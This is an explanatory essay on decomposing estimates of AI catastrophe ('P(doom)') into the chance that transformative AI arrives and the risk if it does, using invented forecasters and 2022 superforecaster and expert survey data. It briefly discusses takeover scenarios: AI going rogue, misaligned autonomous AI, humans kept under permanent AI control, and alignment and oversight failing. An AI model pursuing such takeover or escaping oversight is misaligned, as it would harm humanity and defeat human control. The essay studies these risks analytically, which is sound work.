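# How much of a low AI catastrophe estimate comes from doubt about timelines?

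## What does it mean to split an AI catastrophe estimate into two factors?

People who work on or worry about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster for humanity, which is usually called P(doom). Published estimates range from zero to above 99%, partly because people disagree about how dangerous very advanced AI would be, and partly because they disagree about whether anyone will build it by the date they have in mind. A low estimate can therefore come from thinking that such AI would be fairly safe, or from thinking that it probably won't be built by then.

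Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Owen, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 1%. Ruth thinks very advanced AI has a 2% chance of arriving by then, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Owen thinks it has a 95% chance of arriving, and only about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Then AI progress speeds up well beyond what either expected. Ruth raises her 2% to 40% and Owen raises his 95% to 99%, but neither changes their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if very advanced AI arrives.

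| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that very advanced AI arrives by 2050 | 2% | 95% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 50% | 1.05% |
| Estimate before the news | 1% | 1% |
| Estimate after the news | 20% | 1.04% |
| Estimate if arrival were certain | 50% | 1.05% |

Ruth's estimate is now twenty times what it was, though she has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous. Owen's has hardly changed, and never could have changed much, because news about arrival can at most remove his 5% doubt. News about the danger would affect Owen's estimate more. Suppose some incident convinces both of them that advanced AI is certain to cause catastrophe if it arrives. On their original timelines, Ruth's estimate would rise to 2% and Owen's to 95%.

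### The identity and its terms

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Write T for the arrival of transformative AI by a stated date, and D for a catastrophe that AI causes. P(D|T), which reads "the probability of D given T", is the probability of both together divided by the probability of T. If fifty out of a hundred equally likely futures contain T, and ten of those fifty also contain D, then P(D|T) is 10/50, or 20%. Every future either contains T or lacks it, so:

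P(D) = P(T) × P(D|T) + P(not T) × P(D|not T)

P(T) is the timeline factor, P(D|T) is the conditional risk, and the last product is the remainder term. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) gives a shorter version in words, in which the risk from superintelligent AI this century depends on how likely people are to create it in that time and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. This version needs no remainder term because superintelligence cannot do harm if it doesn't exist.

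Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive or economic work that people do. Many writers use the two terms almost interchangeably, but each author sets a different test, and P(T) changes with the test. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) count AI as transformative only when unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They note that this bar is somewhat higher than the one for AGI, and they cite researchers who hold that AGI is already here. For those researchers, P(T) is 1 if the test is AGI, but less than 1 if the test is Growiec and Prettner's.

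The horizon is the date by which the catastrophe must occur to count, and it is often later than the date for arrival. Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival dates from different sources, ranging from 2027 to 2047. Given that range, a forecaster whose horizon is 2030 has much more room for doubt about timing than one whose horizon is 2100.

D needs to be defined as carefully as T, because three different outcomes have similar names. A large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" as a world with fewer than 5,000 people left. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord defines "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An event can meet one of these definitions without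 meeting the others. Ord says the Black Death may have killed one person in ten worldwide but posed no existential risk. If AI kept humans alive under its permanent control, that would be an existential catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would die.

### What belongs in the remainder

Misuse of AI that is far short of transformative is the clearest example of a risk outside the conditional estimate. A group might design a pathogen with the help of such a model, or an automated attack on power grids might get out of hand. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI need not surpass people at everything to be a threat, and adds that a virus could destroy humanity despite having virtually no intelligence. Misuse of transformative AI does count toward the conditional risk. Growiec and Prettner leave accidents and malicious use out of their model of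 AI takeover, so they say the total risk is greater than the one they analyse.

The remainder also includes catastrophes caused by AI that arrives after the date for T. If that date is 2050 and the horizon for D is 2100, an AI that arrives in 2060 and kills most of humanity in 2080 counts under "not T", although it is exactly the sort of event people have in mind when they talk about the conditional risk. A longer gap between the two dates leaves room for more such cases.

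The remainder, which is the risk from worlds without transformative AI, matters most when doubt about timelines is strongest. Suppose those worlds carry a 0.5% risk. Owen gives them a 5% chance, so they add only 0.025 percentage points to his estimate. Ruth gives them a 98% chance, so they add 0.49 points, about half of her 1% total. Dividing that total by her 2% chance of transformative AI would suggest that she thinks such AI has a 50% chance of ending badly. Subtracting the remainder first gives about 25%.

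### Two published estimates with both factors

Ord's book, *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. Ord split this figure into two factors in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity stays in charge of its future if that happens at about 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of losing control, and 50% times 20% is 10%. The 50% matches what surveys of AI experts and of the public had found, and Ord thought it hard to defend a wildly different number. The 20% has weaker support, mainly that the people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) find it extremely difficult and are not that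 hopeful.

Ord also says in that interview that a critic who put the risk at 2% would not really be far from him, since in so uncertain a field a modest amount of evidence can shift a person's estimate by a factor of five. That may be true for deciding whether to act, but it is less true for working out what would change the critic's mind. If the critic sees a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives in the period covered and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it does, they think advanced AI would very probably be safe, and faster progress could at most double their estimate. If they instead see a 10% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of catastrophe, they agree completely with Ord about the danger, and their estimate would pass his 10% if they came to expect AI soon.

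Bengio's figure dates from July 2023, when he told an interviewer that he got to around 20% for a catastrophic outcome. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two alone multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have pulled the result down. Bengio's FAQ offers a likely candidate. It asks readers to fill in four probabilities:

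- a, that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford;
- b, given a, that someone will order it to do something catastrophic;
- c, given a, that someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- d, that existing defences will hold even so.

The risk is then a × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)] × (1 − d). If b and c are independent, the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them comes true, which is 51% when each is 30%. The FAQ gives no values. If a is 50% and the bracket is a little over 50%, a total of 20% requires a chance of just under 80% that defences fail. The factors after a make up the conditional risk, which is 20/50, or 40%.

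Ord and Bengio both have a timeline factor of one half, so setting it to one doubles their estimates, to 20% and 40% respectively. But Ord's factor covers a century and Bengio's a decade. In the FAQ, Bengio gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. That puts P(T) at about 97% by the twentieth year, so the same conditional risk would give him an estimate of roughly 39% without any new evidence. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord again in July 2026, reports that Ord still thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Such doubt lowers a ten-year estimate substantially but a hundred-year estimate only slightly.

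Setting P(T) to one does not change the other assumptions. As McAleese points out, Ord's 10% already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk, and would be higher without it. The FAQ's chain, by contrast, assumes that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way. Its definition of catastrophe is also broader than Ord's and includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. Some of the gap between 20% and 40% may come from these differences rather than from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

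### The branch where advanced AI never comes

Philosophers and economists who model AI risk formally treat the failure of T as a separate branch. Joe Carlsmith's well-known six-premise argument does too, since its first premise is about timing. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four ways humanity might survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. If neither happens, powerful AI may have goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Doom requires all four to fail, and they estimate the chance of each failure assuming the earlier ones have already happened. P(T) is the chance that neither plateau happens, and P(D|T) is the chance that alignment and oversight then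 both fail.

The ban lowers P(T) even if the forecaster has no doubts about the technology. Someone with a timeline factor of 10% may think AGI is technically close but expect governments to stop it.

This scheme has no remainder term because of how it defines "extremely powerful". *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, uses the phrase for AI with the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so a technical plateau rules out AI strong enough to destroy humanity, whether through terrorists or by going rogue. This definition can change which factor explains a person's low estimate. Suppose Owen's reason for his 1% is that AI will transform the economy but never be able to overpower anyone. Under the Industrial Revolution test, he has a high timeline factor and a low conditional risk, but under the paper's definition he believes in a technical plateau, and his low estimate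 comes from the same branch as Ruth's. The paper also uses a time frame of a few thousand years. Over that span, as it acknowledges, objections such as a shortage of training data lose most of their force, and Ruth's 2% by 2050 could be compatible with a 90% chance that extremely powerful AI eventually arrives.

Growiec and Prettner use p(doom) in its usual sense, the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, and p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction after superintelligent, transformative AI arrives.

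### Why a bare P(doom) is ambiguous

Most people who give a P(doom) don't say what it is conditional on. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things the term can mean: AI kills everyone within five to ten years, AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years, everyone dies shortly after AGI arrives, or everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives. King objects that each meaning raises a different dispute, so one person may be arguing about whether language models can lead to AGI while the other is arguing about whether superintelligence is hard to align. People can also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines two people who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing it. One reports a P(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, because only one of them calls that outcome doom.

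One person can also honestly give very different estimates for different dates. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI but that real AGI would probably be hard to align. They may give a high estimate for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

Estimates quoted in 2026 are hard to compare because they often leave out the time frame or whether they assume AGI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and Dario Amodei's 25% for things going very badly, without either detail for any of them. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. In October, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% on the condition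 that someone creates superintelligence. The two could still agree completely. If both thought superintelligence had a one in five chance of arriving within that decade, Irving's 50% would become about 10%. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is as high as Ord's figure for a whole century, but the survey covered 24 categories of risk, and some of what the experts feared may not need transformative AI.

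Careful writers also mix the two kinds of number. McAleese's summary of how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe lists Ord's 10% alongside 18% from a 2014 expert survey. The 18% assumes that machines able to do most human jobs exist. Ord's 10%, which McAleese does label as a figure for the 21st century, includes an even chance that no such machines arrive. If Ord's figure also assumed that they exist, it would be 20%, slightly above the surveyed experts' figure instead of well below it.

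Leaving the remainder aside, a figure known to be unconditional still gives a lower bound on both factors, because a product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them. An unconditional 50% implies that the timeline factor and the conditional risk are each at least 50%. An unconditional 1% implies only that each is at least 1%, which fits Ruth, Owen and everyone in between.

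## How can the part due to timelines be measured?

Ruth and Owen are easy to tell apart because each has one extreme factor. Ines, another invented forecaster, gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate is also 1%, but it isn't obvious which of her two doubts lowers it more. Three reasonable ways of working this out can give different answers because they measure different things. For now, we assume that worlds without transformative AI carry no risk, so there is no remainder and the arithmetic stays simple.

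### Substitution

The simplest method is to set P(T) to 1, which leaves only the conditional risk. This is how Ruth's estimate became 50% and Owen's 1.05%, and it raises Ines's from 1% to 5%. The estimate grows by a factor of 1/P(T), which is 5 for Ines and 50 for Ruth.

This works even if arrival and danger are related. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same identity to a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a permanent loss such as extinction, and note that the multiplication rule doesn't require the two to be independent. Ines may believe that whatever makes an AI able to transform the economy also makes it dangerous, and her 5% already reflects that. But substitution assumes that she would keep her 5% as she became surer of arrival. She might not, if the news that made her surer also made her expect AI sooner and she thinks early arrival is more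 dangerous than late.

### The timeline share

Substitution shows how far an estimate would move, but not how much of its distance below certainty comes from timelines. Measuring that share in percentage points gives different answers depending on which factor is changed first. Suppose we start from certainty about both factors, which gives an estimate of 100%, and put in Ruth's numbers one at a time. Lowering P(T) to 2% first takes the estimate from 100% to 2%, and lowering the conditional risk to 50% then takes it to 1%. In that order, timelines account for 98 of the 99 points. If the conditional risk is lowered first, the estimate falls from 100% to 50% and timelines then take it to 1%, so they account for only 49 points.

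Banks face the same problem when they try to identify which part of a loss forecast went wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts sales of $32 (16 units at $2) when actual sales are $10 (10 units at $1). Correcting the price first removes $16 of the $22 error, and correcting the volume then removes the other $6. Correcting the volume first removes $12 and leaves $10 for the price. The results differ because $6 of the error exists only when both numbers are too high, and whichever correction comes first is credited with all of it.

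Mei and Lin describe two ways around this. One is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The other is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. For Ruth, timelines account for 74% of the drop from certainty with averaging and 85% with logarithms.

Logarithms are the better choice here. They treat a fall from 100% to 50% and a fall from 2% to 1% as equal, since both are halvings, whereas in percentage points the larger fall counts fifty times as much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report on why sceptics and worried experts disagree, also use logarithms, on the grounds that probabilities are more multiplicative than additive. The formula is:

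timeline share = ln P(T) / ln [P(T) × P(D|T)]

The part due to timelines is easiest to measure in halvings. Going from 100% to 2% takes about 5.6 halvings, and going to 50% takes one. Ruth's 1% is therefore about 6.6 halvings from 100%, and timelines account for 5.6 of them, or 85%. Ines's 20% for timelines is 2.3 halvings and her 5% is another 4.3, so her timeline share is 35%. Owen's timeline share is about 1%.

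The timeline share is above one half exactly when P(T) is smaller than P(D|T). If a forecaster has stated only a timeline and a total, we can check instead whether P(T) is below the square root of the total. For a 1% estimate, this means the forecaster must give transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving, and for a 0.01% estimate, less than a 1% chance.

### Comparing two groups

When two groups disagree, divide one group's estimate by the other's. The ratio splits in the same way as the estimates do:

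P₁(D) / P₂(D) = [P₁(T) / P₂(T)] × [P₁(D|T) / P₂(D|T)]

Suppose a worried group puts P(T) at 80% and the conditional risk at 25%, so its estimate of catastrophe is 20%. A sceptical group puts them at 20% and 1%, so its estimate is 0.2%. The worried group's estimate is 100 times as high, with timelines contributing a factor of 4 and the conditional risk a factor of 25. On a log scale, timelines account for ln 4 / ln 100, or 30%, of the gap, and the conditional risk for the other 70%.

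A contribution can also be negative. Suppose the sceptics give T a 90% chance and a conditional risk of 0.2%, while the worried group gives T a 60% chance and a conditional risk of 30%. Their estimates are then 0.18% and 18%, which is again a hundredfold gap. Timelines contribute −9% of the gap and the conditional risk contributes 109%, so agreeing on timelines would widen the gap to 150-fold.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which two people disagree only about what happens before or without a catastrophe from AGI:

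| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of doom with AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of doom without AGI | 60% | 0.4% |
| Overall chance of doom | 60% | 1% |

Alice and Bob have the same conditional risk, so splitting the ratio attributes their disagreement to timelines. The value of discrimination, the measure Rosenberg and colleagues use, attributes less of it to timelines. It measures how much two people's disagreement would shrink, on average, once both learned whether AGI had arrived. If AGI arrives, Alice and Bob both say 60%, so they agree. If it doesn't, Alice stays at 60% while Bob drops to 0.4%, and they are further apart than before. With each outcome weighted at 50%, as a compromise between Alice's 99% and Bob's 1% chance of AGI arriving, their disagreement shrinks by about 40%. The figure is this low because Alice, oddly, thinks doom is as likely without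 AGI as with it. If she accepted Bob's 0.4% for a world without AGI, learning whether AGI had arrived would end their disagreement either way.

### When the measures disagree

Three more invented forecasters show how far apart the measures can be.

| | P(T) | P(D\|T), the estimate after substitution | Estimate now | Increase on substitution | Timeline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | 50% | 1% | 50-fold | 85% |
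| Owen | 95% | 1.05% | 1% | 1.05-fold | 1% |
| Ines | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5-fold | 35% |
| Mina | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 20-fold | 43% |
| Piet | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 100-fold | 54% |
| Lena | 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.5-fold | 57% |

If Mina were sure that transformative AI was coming, her estimate would rise twentyfold, but only to 2%. She would still think a catastrophe unlikely, so the size of the rise makes timelines look more decisive than they are. Her timeline share, the part of her distance below certainty that comes from timelines, is less than half. Piet's share is more than half, but his estimate would also reach only 2%, after rising a hundredfold. Lena's share is higher than Piet's, though her estimate isn't low to begin with.

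Substitution is the right measure for predicting how someone would react to faster AI progress. The timeline share is better for explaining why a single estimate is as low as it is. Splitting the ratio explains why two estimates differ, which may have a different cause. If two groups both give T a 5% chance but put the conditional risk at 80% and 4%, their estimates are 4% and 0.2%. The timeline share of the higher estimate is 93%, but timelines explain none of the twentyfold gap between the groups.

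A workable rule is to call an estimate "mainly due to timelines" when its timeline share is above one half, and to always give the conditional risk with it. Piet's estimate is then "mainly due to timelines, with a 2% risk if transformative AI arrives". Without the 2%, a reader would probably group him with Ruth, who thinks transformative AI is 25 times as dangerous as he does.

The cutoff of one half is somewhat arbitrary, and Piet and Mina are close enough to it that small changes in their numbers would swap their labels. It also compares doubt about timing with all other doubts combined. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) warns that putting an argument into very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen. If Mina's 2% comes from four further steps, each with a probability of about 38%, timing is easily her largest single doubt, even though its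 share is still 43%.

Researchers who study forecasting often use a different measure, the value of information. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models pick informative questions, defines it as the average reduction in uncertainty about the main question from learning the answer to a smaller one. By this measure, learning whether transformative AI will arrive by 2050 would remove about 75% of Ruth's uncertainty about catastrophe and less than 1% of Owen's. These figures are close to their timeline shares, but Dai and colleagues caution that different measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently. For example, someone might give transformative AI a 1 in 10,000 chance, be sure that it would cause a catastrophe, and see a 1% risk from weaker AI. Substitution raises this person's estimate of catastrophe from about 1% to 100%. But the value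 of information is under 1% of their total uncertainty, because they are almost sure they would learn that transformative AI isn't coming.

### When the forecaster never stated the conditional risk

Many people who give a P(doom) never say what they would think if transformative AI arrived. If they have also given a timeline, their two numbers put a ceiling on the conditional risk. The remainder can't be negative, so P(D) is at least P(T) × P(D|T), and therefore:

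P(D|T) ≤ P(D) / P(T)

Someone who puts AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5% and transformative AI by 2100 at 50% cannot consistently put the risk of catastrophe given transformative AI above 1%. An exact timeline estimate isn't always necessary. Someone who thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive this century, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in that time at 1%, must put the conditional risk below 2%.

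The ceiling is informative only for people who expect transformative AI. If the person with the 0.5% estimate gives T a 1% chance, the ceiling is 50%, so their conditional risk could be 50% or 0.1%. If they give T a 0.5% chance or less, the ceiling is 100% or more and rules out nothing. The inequality can therefore show that a low estimate would stay low if transformative AI arrived, but not that it would become high.

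Showing that an estimate would rise if transformative AI were certain to arrive requires a lower bound on the risk if it arrives, which in turn requires an assumption about the risk if it doesn't. If we assume that Ruth's estimate of the risk without transformative AI is at most 0.5%, her estimate of the risk with it is between about 25% and 50%.

### Common mistakes

The timeline share can be misleading if the estimates for catastrophe and AI arrival use different dates. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. With the 2050 figure, the ceiling on the conditional risk is 20% and the timeline share could be as high as 50%. With the 2100 figure, they are 5% and 7%. Depending on the figure used, the same person can look like a borderline timeline sceptic or like someone who thinks AI is fairly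 safe. The 2100 figure is better because the 2050 figure leaves every catastrophe from later AI in the remainder. Even a shared date isn't perfect, because an AI that arrives in December 2099 has little time to do harm before 2100.

Multiplying the median P(T) by the median conditional risk can give a figure far from the median catastrophe estimate. If one forecaster gives T a 1% chance with a conditional risk of 90%, a second gives 90% and 1%, and a third gives 60% and 60%, their estimates are 0.9%, 0.9% and 36%. Both medians are 60%, so their product is 36%, forty times the median estimate of 0.9%. The medians also suggest that the group doubts arrival and danger equally, which is true of only the third forecaster.

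It is safer to calculate the share for each person first and then count how many shares are above one half. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) similarly calculates the value of information for each forecaster before averaging, and notes that the group's average updates can give quite a different impression.

Taking the two factors from different groups can produce impossible probabilities. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives the example of an AI system in which one component puts a Republican win at 60% and another puts a Democratic win at 60%. Either number could be right, but they add up to 120%. Similarly, if one survey puts transformative AI at 5% and another puts a catastrophe caused by transformative AI at 10%, the implied conditional risk is 200%. Kotawala points out that averaging avoids this problem when every component answers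 every question. The three forecasters' average P(T) is about 50%, and their average probability of T and D together is 12.6%. Dividing the second average by the first gives a conditional risk of about 25%, which is possible, though none of the three believes it.

The timeline share can be wrong if it is calculated from estimates of different outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, they give an 8% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies and a 0.8% chance of extinction, so their overall estimate for extinction is 0.4%. A reader who sees only the 8% and the 0.4%, and assumes both refer to the same outcome, will conclude that the forecaster gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving. The reader will then calculate a timeline share of 54%, when the share for extinction is 13%.

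Similar names make it easy to mix up estimates of different outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues define an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. McCaslin and colleagues, also at the Forecasting Research Institute, ask about the population falling below 5,000. If AI reduced humanity to 500,000 people for a million years, that would count under the first definition but not the second.

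**Leaving out the remainder.** Dividing a total by P(T) without first subtracting the remainder makes the conditional risk look too high, as it did for Ruth. For Bob, it gives 100% instead of his real 60%. Multiplying the factors without adding the remainder makes the total too low. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calls the product of its premises' probabilities a lower bound because an AI catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dropping the remainder means assuming it is zero.

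The error is largest for someone who thinks transformative AI would make no difference to the risk. If they give transformative AI a 10% chance and see a 1% risk of catastrophe with or without it, their total is 1%. Ignoring the remainder implies a conditional risk of 10% and a timeline share of one half, even though changing their timelines would not change their estimate.

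## What did the superforecasters and experts of 2022 say about each factor?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity. About half were superforecasters, whose records of accuracy come mostly from short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The institute then surveyed many of the same people about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, which provides estimates of both factors from two groups that disagree.

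### How the tournament worked

Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in teams that mixed the two. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written arguments as well as for good forecasts.

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes for them. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting contests a poor fit for existential risk. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored highest.

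People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates. In the best-scoring fifth of each group, the median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though the expert fifth was only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted each other well, and that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their scores may reflect that familiarity more than insight into AI.

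The medians for everyone who answered were much further apart:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The stalemate led to the 2023 follow-up project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

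### Multiplying the two factors

The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out during that time. Unlike the tournament, the survey didn't reward accuracy or have people discuss the questions in teams. Replies came from 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. This definition is close to the Industrial Revolution test for transformative AI.

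Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the survey's timelines (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), and her article on AI risk gives the conditional estimates. She compares the survey answers with the same people's tournament forecasts, which were somewhat lower than the full groups'.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
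| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| AGI by 2070 and extinction by 2100 (multiplied) | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (tournament forecast) | 0.225% | 2% |

In both groups, the product of the two factors is about three fifths of the overall estimate. If the remainder term accounts for the rest, superforecasters saw a risk of about 0.11% in worlds without AGI by 2070, and experts saw a risk of about 1%. Some of this risk presumably comes from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, and some from weaker AI. But multiplying the median factors need not give the median overall estimate, which may explain part of the gap.

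The tournament also asked specifically about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked respondents to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the probability of "human extinction", without naming a cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the survey's conditional figures. If everyone read the survey question literally, assuming AGI seems not to have changed the typical respondent's estimate of extinction risk. That is hard to believe, since these respondents ranked AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk. Many probably thought the question was about extinction from AI. On either reading, 1% and 6% are upper limits on the groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI if AGI arrives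 by 2070.

These numbers are easy to confuse. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls the figures for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, but those are the figures for extinction from all causes.

Assuming AGI by 2070, which sets the timeline factor to one, raises the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate is only half of what the experts gave without it. The timeline share is 31% for the superforecasters and 36% for the experts, so doubt about timelines is not the main reason that either group's median estimate of extinction is low.

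Doubt about timelines may be the larger factor in some individual low estimates, but the medians don't show how many. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance. Timelines could be the larger factor for one of them only if they also thought AGI more likely than not to cause extinction. Their overall estimate would then be above 25%, which is not low. Among the other 74%, timelines would be the larger factor for someone who gave AGI a 0.5% chance and extinction a 1% chance if AGI arrived, but not for someone who gave 10% and 1%.

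### Catastrophe is a closer call

The published conditional estimates cover only extinction, so the conditional risk for catastrophe has to come from the totals. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and a 13% chance of AGI, so their conditional risk is at most about 16%. At 16%, the timeline share is 53%. If two fifths of the 2.13% is remainder, as it was for extinction, the conditional risk is a little under 10% and the timeline share is 46%.

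The experts' 12% chance of catastrophe and 20% chance of AGI by 2070 give a ceiling of 60% on the chance of catastrophe given AGI, and a timeline share of 76%. Removing the same two fifths of the catastrophe estimate lowers these to 36% and 61%. On the survey's AGI timelines, then, the experts' catastrophe estimate is low mainly because of doubt about timelines, while for the superforecasters this may or may not be the main reason. These figures are rough because they combine the full groups' catastrophe forecasts with the survey respondents' timelines, and because the AGI forecasts run to 2070 while the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100.

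### Splitting the ninefold gap

Among survey respondents, the experts' 2% for extinction is about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. The products of the two factors differ by about the same ratio:

1.2% / 0.13% = (20% / 13%) × (6% / 1%) ≈ 1.5 × 6 ≈ 9.2

On a log scale, timelines account for 19% of this gap and the conditional risk for 81%. The remainder makes little difference. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% probability of AGI and changed nothing else, their total would rise from 0.225% to 0.29%. If they instead adopted the experts' 6% conditional risk, it would rise to 0.88%.

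The two groups disagree less about danger over a longer horizon. By 2200, the experts' conditional risk is 7%, a little over twice the superforecasters' 3%, and timelines account for a third of the gap between the products. Taken at face value, these answers put two thirds of the superforecasters' post-AGI extinction risk in the 22nd century, and one seventh of the experts'. Answers as round as 1% and 3% can't support much precision, but an end date of 2100 clearly leaves out more of the superforecasters' concern than of the experts'.

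### Why economic growth gives a different answer

Survey participants also estimated the chance of "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Growth is normally around 3% a year. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and experts 15%. Assuming it happened, the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% according to superforecasters and 3% according to experts.

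By this test, the product is 0.038% for the superforecasters and 0.45% for the experts, about twelve times as high. The two groups differ by a factor of four on timelines and a factor of three on conditional risk, so timelines now account for 56% of the gap.

The two groups disagree about what AGI would do to the economy. Moving from the AGI test to the growth test cuts the superforecasters' timeline factor by more than two thirds, but the experts' by only a quarter. If only AGI could cause the economic boom in the growth test, superforecasters thought AGI would bring one by 2070 in about 29% of cases, and experts in 75%. Doubt about how much AGI would change the world lowers the conditional risk under the AGI test and the timeline factor under the growth test.

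The experts' conditional risk also falls by half, from 6% to 3%, which makes the groups' estimates of the danger look closer. Strangely, on the same assumption about booms, the drop implies that the experts thought AGI without a boom had a 15% chance of ending in extinction, five times the risk of AGI with one. They may have been thinking of an AI that kills everyone before the economy has time to grow, but with 23 respondents the result could easily be noise.

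Growth is also the less useful test because most of the estimated risk falls outside a boom. Extinction after a boom makes up only 17% of the superforecasters' total risk and 23% of the experts'. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 15% chance of a boom, their total would reach 0.32%. If they instead adopted the experts' 3% risk of extinction given a boom, it would reach 0.30%. Either change would leave the experts' estimate more than six times as high. Timelines explain more than half of the disagreement about extinction after a boom, but that is a small part of the disagreement about extinction from AI.

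### The timeline factor depends on the question

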